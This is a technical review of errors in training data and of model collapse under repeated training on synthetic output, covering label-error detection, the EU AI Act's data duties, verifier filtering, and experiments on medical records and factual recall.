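For one crystal, the formula implied 12 linking molecules and four solvent molecules, but the stored file had 16 and eight because it listed alternative positions of the same molecules as if all were occupied at once. LitMOF generated 1,728 possible arrangements and used a model of atomic forces to compare their energies. Two had the lowest energy, and some of the others had atoms far too close together.

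The system repaired 9,277 invalid entries in one major database, about 69% of those it could have repaired. It also found 8,771 metal-organic frameworks (MOFs) that papers described but the main crystal archive did not contain.

LitMOF repairs a structure to match the formula in the paper, so it can't correct a mistake in the paper itself. If the LLM misreads the formula, LitMOF could also produce a consistent but wrong structure. The repairs are in a new database, LitMOF-DB, and copies of the old entries elsewhere remain unchanged. Kim and colleagues found that structural errors changed which materials ranked highest for capturing carbon dioxide from air, so anyone who screened the old entries may need to repeat the screening.

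### Why a trained model keeps the error

Correcting a dataset does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. Training spreads the influence of millions of examples across the same weights, so the model has no separate entry for each record that a developer could replace, as they could in a database. The model keeps the error until its developer retrains it or adjusts it in some other way.

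Retraining may not be enough if the old version is still common elsewhere. Gracia searched for the corrected wording of the 60 Internet-standard errors found in web text, and found it for only two of them in pages collected after the error was reported. A developer who fixes the official document but keeps the web pages would still train the next model on the old wording. In the meantime, putting the corrected document in the prompt can help if the system retrieves the right version.

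A trained model can also help to find wrong labels in its own training data. The obvious method is to look for examples where the model disagrees with the label, but this fails once the model has learned the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, use the gradient instead, which describes how training on an example would change the model's weights. For each example they calculate

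q = |g| / ‖g‖₁

where g is the gradient and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its elements. Learning a label makes the gradient smaller, but dividing by its size leaves the pattern of weights that the example would change.

Suppose a picture of a cat is labeled "dog". Its pattern doesn't match the typical dog pattern, because the picture shows a cat, or the typical cat pattern, because the label is wrong. The method changes the label to the closest alternative, here "cat", and recalculates the pattern. If the new pattern fits the typical cat pattern better than the old one fit the typical dog pattern, the method flags the example.

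In one set of images, 40.2% of the human labels were wrong, and the model had learned 99% of those wrong labels by the end of training. Flagging labels that differed from the model's predictions therefore found only 1% of the errors. The new method found 72%, and 97% of the labels it flagged were in fact wrong. On images with 100 possible labels, it found only 31 to 45% of the errors, depending on the model.

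The share of flagged examples also gives an estimate of the error rate:

estimated rate = true rate × recall / precision

In the first example, the estimate is 40.2% × 0.72 / 0.97, or about 30%. This is too low because the wrong labels the method misses outnumber the correct labels it flags, so the estimate is not a substitute for a random audit.

Retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy on clean test data in all 22 settings with wrong image labels, by 11.6 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples made little difference. Most of these datasets had far more errors than a well-run database would, and every example had a label from a fixed list of classes. Li and colleagues also tested text classification, but a false sentence in a web corpus has no class label to swap. The method also requires the model's weights and the original training examples, which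 outside auditors of commercial models can rarely access.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers both wrong records and omissions in the data used for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of some products. Article 10 requires developers to train, validate and test these systems on data that is relevant to their purpose, representative enough and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). The amended version in *Article 10 data and data governance* keeps this requirement. According to the Act's introduction, the requirement also applies to labels (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 67*).

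This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 10 sets no maximum error rate. The European standards for high-risk systems, apart from one on quality management, were still in development in October, so developers have no complete set of agreed technical rules.

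Providers of general-purpose models, such as LLMs, have a separate duty under Article 53 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The chapter on these models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. A summary can show that a provider used a particular legal or scientific collection, but to find out whether a corrected passage reached the model, a reader would also need to know which version of the collection the provider used and have a record of what the provider changed.

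## Repeated training on model output: evidence for and against collapse

Text written by one model often helps train the next, whose text helps train the one after that. Even if each round loses very little quality or variety, the losses could add up. Researchers call the result model collapse, but they define it in several ways and sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same finding.

### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

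The mathematics is easiest to follow when the model is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) instead of a language model. The first model has the mean and variance of n real data points drawn from a Gaussian with variance σ². Each later model has the mean and variance of n new points drawn from the model before it, with all earlier points discarded.

The standard way to fit a Gaussian, called maximum likelihood, measures the spread around the sample's own mean. That mean lies in the middle of the sample, so the calculated variance is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average. The next round starts from the smaller variance and shrinks it again. After t rounds, the expected variance is

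σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts, because each round adds a new random error to it. The mean's expected squared error equals the variance lost, which is 63% of σ² here. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* reaches a similar conclusion using a measure of information loss, to which drift and narrowing contribute equally.

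Most runs keep less variance than the average, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. In the example, a typical run keeps about 13% of the variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average but not the typical run, which then keeps about 36%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) recommends defining collapse by what is likely to happen in a single run, since nobody can afford to train a large model many times and average the results.

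Rare values disappear first. In the original distribution, 4.6% of values lie more than 2σ from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays in place, only about 0.1% of values lie that far out.

Sampling error of this kind hardly narrows a large dataset. With a million values, ten rounds remove about 0.001% of the variance. But even in a huge corpus, a rare fact may appear in only a few records. Suppose three of a million pages mention a certain fact, and each page of the next corpus copies a randomly chosen page from the last one. The chance that the fact has disappeared is 5% after one round, 39% after five and 60% after ten, and once it is gone it can't return. A fact that starts on 1,000 pages is almost certain to survive all ten rounds.

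The way models generate text causes a further loss. As Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) explain in *FORTIFAI*, common generation settings favour likely words, so even a model that had learned the true distribution perfectly would write too much about common cases. If a Gaussian generator never produces the most extreme 10% of its values, the variance falls to 62% of the original after one round of training and 9% after five. A larger corpus does not reduce this loss.

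### Keeping the old data

Model collapse became widely known in July 2024, when *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They found that indiscriminate training on model output causes "irreversible defects", in which the tails of the original distribution disappear. They demonstrated this in language models, small image generators and mixtures of Gaussians.

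In the Gaussian example, each round discards all earlier data. In the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked what happens if developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) summarises the result for linear regression, where the test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round replaces the data, but stays below a fixed limit if each round adds to it.

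The Gaussian example shows why. Suppose every round adds a batch the same size as the original. The tenth batch is only a tenth of the pool, so its random error moves the mean a tenth as far as it would if the batch were the whole pool, and adds a hundredth as much to the squared error. Across rounds, these contributions add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. If each batch instead replaces the previous one, they add up as 1 + 1 + 1 + … for as long as the variance has not shrunk much.

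Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove a limit of this kind for batches of any size. If the pool starts with 100 real values, the expected variance never falls below 98% of σ², however much synthetic data follows. Without new real data, though, the estimate never gets much better than the original 100 values allow.

They also consider a more realistic case, in which every new batch mixes real and synthetic data and nobody can tell them apart. Let αₜ be the synthetic share of the batch added in round t, and wₜ the share of the whole pool that this batch makes up. The estimates converge to the truth if, and only if,

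Σ (1 − αₜ)wₜ = ∞

Each term is the amount of new real data as a share of the pool. Any constant share of real data in each batch is enough, even 1%. With batches of equal size, wₜ shrinks roughly as 1/t, so the real share of each batch can even approach zero if it falls slowly enough. A share that falls as 1/log t is enough, but one that falls as 1/√t is not.

However, convergence can be very slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error of the mean falls as fast as it would with real data alone. If 90% is synthetic, the squared error eventually falls in proportion to t^(−0.2), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds. Turgeman and Tirer conclude that detecting and removing synthetic data remains useful in practice.

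*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* seems to contradict part of this, since it proves that gradually reducing the share of real data always fails in the long run. The findings probably differ because the paper studies training without the old data. Each round then adds a new error of about the same size, and a shrinking share of real data eventually can't correct it.

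Keeping old data does not prevent collapse in every kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that it does under standard statistical assumptions. The paper also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, where a method that works well on real data collapses quickly even though no data is discarded.

### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions.

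| What changes | Collapse means that |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data | it rises sharply |
| | it rises at all |
| | it grows without limit over the rounds |
| Range of the output | variety shrinks towards zero |
| | whole groups of data disappear or blur together |
| | rare cases disappear |
| | output appears that real data would never contain |
| Value of more data | extra data improves the model less than it should |

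The error of the Gaussian fitted to accumulating data rises above that of the first fit but stays bounded, so the model collapses under some of these definitions and not under others.

The same thing happens with real experiments. In one, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited a graph of the same results as evidence that collapse had not occurred. Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined an early version of the work by Shumailov and colleagues, in which a small language model was repeatedly trained on its own text. Its perplexity on real text rose and then settled at 12.5 to 50% above the starting value. Although this average error stopped growing, the later models began to write text that the original model would never have produced.

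Dohmatob and colleagues proved that a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This result, called strong model collapse, uses the last definition in the table. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the share as 0.1%, while Shabgahi and colleagues give it as 1%. How much this matters depends on how much error remains when the model stops improving. For example, if 1% of the values in an average are 5 degrees too high, the average stays 0.05 degrees too high however many values come in, which meets the definition even though few users would notice.

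Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their data after each model and train the next only on synthetic text. In practice, training sets have grown. The training data for Meta's Llama models went from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion in three versions. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that ordinary practice avoids the catastrophic scenarios, but they regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat that deserves more attention.

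More realistic tests find slower damage. Shabgahi and colleagues trained language models in six stages, adding new human-written text each time while the share of real text fell from 100% to about 15%. They could not reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages. Their test is still harsher than simply accumulating data, because the latest model rewrote all the earlier data at every stage. *SIGMA* (2026) restarted training from the same base model in each of 50 generations, using increasingly synthetic data. A measure of output variety declined slowly but steadily.

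The source of synthetic data matters as well as the amount. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on each other's output. A model that learns only from synthetic data can remain stable if the model that generated the data has stable sources. But it collapses if any chain of training data leads back to a model without stable sources.

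### Adding a verifier

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it, and a good filter can add information that the model lacks. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when the filter is slightly wrong.

They use linear regression, where each output y depends on an input x, unknown true coefficients θ* and random noise. The process starts with a model fitted to real data and then repeats three steps:

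1. The current model generates synthetic examples.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects each one.
3. A new model trains only on the accepted examples.

The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, θ_c, which may differ from the truth. It accepts an example if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here r is how far the coefficients can be from the verifier's own estimate, θ_c, and σ_c is an allowance for noise. The verifier outputs only yes or no, not θ_c itself, but it still pulls the model towards θ_c because it rejects more of the examples that lie far from it.

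After one round, the expected squared error of the new model has three parts:

- the random error from generating a limited number of synthetic examples, which shrinks as their number grows
- the random error left over from the original real data, which filtering reduces
- the bias that the verifier introduces

Filtering therefore reduces variance but adds bias. It improves the model if the lower variance removes more error than the bias adds, which is most likely when real data is scarce and the verifier is accurate.

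Over many rounds, the random error from the original data fades, while the verifier shifts the model in the same direction each time. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to θ_c. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the limit.

#### An example with a biased verifier

Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100, and single measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. A team has four real measurements, which happen to average 94. A model generates values around its current estimate with the same standard deviation. A verifier treats 104 as the true value and accepts anything from 84 to 124.

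In the first round, the model generates values around 94. The verifier rejects the 16% that fall below 84 and almost none at the top, so the accepted values average 96.8, which becomes the new estimate. The table assumes that each round produces enough accepted values that sampling error is negligible.

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth | Share of the model's output that the verifier accepts |
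|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real data) | 94.0 | 6.0 | 84% |
| 1 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 2 | 98.7 | 1.3 | 92% |
| 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 94% |
| 4 | 100.9 | 0.9 | 94% |
| 5 | 101.6 | 1.6 | 95% |
| 10 | 103.4 | 3.4 | 95% |
| Limit | 104.0 | 4.0 | 95% |

The estimate improves for three rounds, passes the true value and then gets worse. The final error of 4 is still smaller than the original 6, so this team ends up with a better estimate even if it never stops. A team that started with an accurate estimate of 100 would lose accuracy from the first round.

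The acceptance rate never falls, so the team can't use it to decide when to stop. They can find out that round 3 was the best only by using real data that the verifier has not influenced.

#### Tests on digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to test filtering a model's output with a verifier before retraining on it. They trained a small image generator on only 500 real images and retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping the 10% of images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. They scored the results by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ overall from real ones, so lower is better. The best model scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated badly.

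The strongest verifier had trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. With verifiers trained on less real data, the generator plateaued early or produced worse images. The verifier also rejected hard-to-generate images more often, which limited variety.

In the second test, a language model with 135 million parameters summarised news articles for 15 rounds. The verifier kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. Without filtering, scores fluctuated around their starting point, so by this measure there was no collapse to prevent. A real verifier would not have human-written summaries to compare with, and counting shared words is a poor test of whether a summary is true.

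### How good the verifier has to be

For yes-or-no labels, a verifier with many faults can be good enough. Yi and colleagues cite work by Yunzhen Feng, Dohmatob and others, who found a sharp threshold between complete failure and perfect accuracy. A simple case shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose the model labels a share p of examples correctly, and the verifier accepts correct labels with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Correct labels are in the majority among the accepted ones if

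p·a > (1 − p)·b

If only 40% of the labels are right, the verifier has to accept correct labels at more than 1.5 times the rate of wrong ones for most of the accepted labels to be right. A verifier that accepts 80% of the correct labels and 50% of the wrong ones is just good enough, because out of every 100 labels it keeps 32 correct ones and 30 wrong ones. With plenty of data, a model that learns the more common label for each kind of example will then learn the right one. If the verifier accepted 55% of the wrong labels, it would keep 33 wrong ones, and the model would learn the wrong label.

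This assumes the errors are random. If the verifier tends to miss the same errors that the generator makes, as models often do, the wrong label can be the majority label for those examples even though the verifier is good on average.

Filtering by preference has a different weakness, which is a loss of variety. Ferbach and colleagues studied repeated training on the outputs that people or a scoring program prefer. They found that the average score rises, but the model eventually produces only the highest-scoring outputs.

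Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and the filter keeps 60% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones. The ratio of short to long answers grows by a factor of 1.5 in each round, so short answers make up 60% of the total after one round and 98% after ten.

Some researchers propose using the model's own confidence as the verifier. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that this can prevent collapse under certain conditions, even without any real data. By contrast, Shabgahi and colleagues' training method ignores words that the model already predicts with high confidence, because such words often indicate machine-written text. By their measure, models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. Confidence is a useful filter only if confident outputs are more often right, and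 repeated training can weaken that correlation.

### Medical records over five generations

The most detailed evidence from a specific field comes from medicine. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a first generation of models on real medical data, then four more generations, each only on the previous generation's output. Every model started from the same base model, so changes between generations came from the data and not from longer training.

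The datasets included 216,307 chest X-ray reports, 790 clinical notes and 1,000 records of glaucoma patients. The text models were GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Qwen3-8B, a much newer model with eight billion parameters.

In the X-ray reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. In the clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 222.

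In the glaucoma records, by contrast, Qwen3-8B's vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Much of the new vocabulary was unrelated to medicine. A team that tracked only vocabulary size would have thought the data was becoming richer.

Another model wrote reports from X-ray images. Each generation received real images but learned what to write from the previous generation's reports. At first, 13.3% of the reports said there were no acute findings when the image showed a critical one. By the last generation, this had risen to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so most of the additional harm came from omissions.

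Two physicians also edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They had to rewrite 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, so the model was poor even before any training on synthetic data. They had to rewrite about 88% of the text from the last two generations.

Some of the study's figures conflict, including the fall in one safety score, which it reports as both 55% and 70%. The share of collapsed lungs that the model detected fell from 82% to 30%, yet the share of reports counted as mentioning a collapsed lung rose from 34% to 95%. Counting phrases such as "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) as mentions would produce this pattern. The general direction is consistent across the datasets, but the exact values may be unreliable.

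#### What helped

He and colleagues tested remedies with GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. The model trained on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real text. The table gives results for the last generation.

| Training data | Perplexity on real reports | Different words in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 |
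| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 | 93 |

More synthetic data did not help. With a quarter real data, perplexity stayed close to its original level, but the model's output contained only 43 different words, fewer than with no real data. A model can therefore still predict real reports well while producing text that is useless as training data. The filter, which favoured unusual real reports and realistic synthetic ones, roughly doubled the vocabulary, but the original had thousands of words.

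With 50% and 75% real data, perplexity fell further, to 6.8 and 6.2. He and colleagues suggest that at least 50 to 75% real data may be necessary, though they expect the threshold to vary between uses.

Sampling error can't explain such rapid losses, because refitting a Gaussian four times to as many samples as there were reports, more than 200,000, would hardly change its variance. The settings that favour likely words are a more plausible cause, because their effect doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The experiment left out the physicians who correct reports in real hospitals and the old records that hospitals keep. He and colleagues describe the experiment as an accelerated version of what might happen without human checks.

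### Losing information before training starts

Repeated use of model-written labels can also remove information before anyone trains the final model. Researchers with thousands of possible predictors, such as the activity of every gene in a cell, often start with variable screening, in which they rank the predictors by how strongly they relate to the outcome and keep only the top ones.

Zhang and Chen examined what happens when each generation's labels come from a model trained on the previous generation's labels. The ranking then reflects what the latest model has learned instead of the real outcome. Suppose there are p unrelated variables and each model trains on r new examples, with r smaller than p. In their simplest case, the expected signal after g generations is

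(r/p)ᵍ

times the original. With 100 variables and 50 examples, it halves in every generation, and only 3% is left after five.

Eventually the ranking carries no information, so screening is no better than picking variables at random. If three of 1,000 variables matter and the researchers keep 50, the chance of keeping all three is then about 1 in 8,500. When variables are related to each other, the ranking can even put irrelevant variables ahead of relevant ones, and a larger sample then only makes that wrong ranking more likely.

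Better labels at a later stage can't undo the damage, because the final model is trained without the discarded variables. Discarding them is like dropping a database column because a model's labels made it look unimportant.

Zhang and Chen tested repeated training on model-generated labels using 71 samples of bacteria that produce riboflavin (vitamin B2), with 4,088 gene measurements per sample. They compared three ranking methods over 100 random splits of the data. When each generation's labels replaced the last, the selected genes increasingly differed from those chosen with real labels. Predictions also got worse, even when the final model was trained on real labels.

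Keeping half of the labels real reduced the damage, and keeping all earlier data gave the best predictions when the final model also trained on the recursive labels. But one of the three ranking methods remained unstable even then. In theory, if only the first batch has real labels, the accumulated data preserves only the signal that batch captured, so a relevant variable that ranked low there by chance can stay low.

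### Fluent text with wrong facts

*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues) describes the evidence on language models as fragmented, because studies use different tools, tests and measures of collapse. Many studies rely on perplexity, which can stay low even when a model writes fluent sentences that are factually wrong.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, measured factual accuracy and fluency separately. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on Wikipedia passages in which 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples were synthetic. After each generation, the model answered 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography and world religions.

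Accuracy fell first, while the model still answered in the right format. With only synthetic data, accuracy began to fall within the first few generations, and the answers later became incoherent. With 25% synthetic data, accuracy fell only in the later generations. On one question about religious history, the model trained on 50% synthetic data gave a wrong answer with 90% confidence in the sixth generation and 98% in the eleventh.

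The original model had also got that question wrong, so that single example is weak evidence. The experiment also had no comparison model trained repeatedly on real passages alone, so some of the loss could come from fine-tuning a question-answering model on short encyclopedia passages, whether real or synthetic. The differences between the three mixtures are stronger evidence that synthetic data contributed.

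Training on passages about world religions slowed the loss of accuracy in that subject by a factor of 15. This may be useful for a specialised model, but it doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge of other subjects.

Shabgahi and colleagues used a more direct test of whether a model remembers its training text. For each paragraph, they wrote five questions, each with a true and a false continuation of the same passage. The model passes a question if it assigns a higher probability to the true continuation. Because both continuations can be equally fluent, the test can measure the model's knowledge separately from its style.

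Repeated rewriting can also remove detail, even when the model is never retrained. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that rephrased clinical notes five times, each time working from its previous version. Classifiers trained on the notes still predicted whether a patient would return to hospital about as well as before, but they became gradually worse at assigning detailed diagnosis codes. A team that tested only the hospital predictions would have missed this loss.

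### What the web and the newest models can show

The most direct measurement of machine-written text on the web is He and Govindan's survey, described earlier, which found that such text dominated at least 20.9% of the sites first archived in the first half of 2026. If each new training batch had the same share of synthetic data, Turgeman and Tirer's Gaussian model would converge as quickly as it does with real data alone. But the figure is a share of new websites rather than words, and it weights large and small sites equally. The archive also contains older, mostly human-written pages, and quality filters change the mix again before training. The figure also doesn't show whether the machine-written pages repeat rare facts correctly, get them wrong or leave them out.

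Leading models have meanwhile kept improving, as Turgeman and Tirer pointed out in November 2026. By then it was common to use models to select, rewrite or generate training data. The models' continued improvement is good evidence against the strongest predictions, in which almost any synthetic data soon makes models useless.

The performance of large models trained with synthetic data is weaker evidence about rare facts, because developers also used more computing power, better training methods and stricter filters. There seems to be no public comparison with an equally large model trained without synthetic data. A larger model can also remember more of the rare facts that remain in its training data, which could hide the loss of others.

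Ordinary tests would barely register the loss of rare facts. Suppose ten of a test's 1,000 questions depend on such facts. A model that loses half of them would score 0.5 percentage points lower, which a small improvement in reasoning would more than offset. Test makers also can't include facts they have never come across.

There is also no established way to find the loss by inspecting the data. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse describe how it develops but give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled corpus is affected. A team could instead choose a random set of rare facts from documents written before 2022, count how many pages in each new version of its corpus still state them correctly, and test each new model on those facts.
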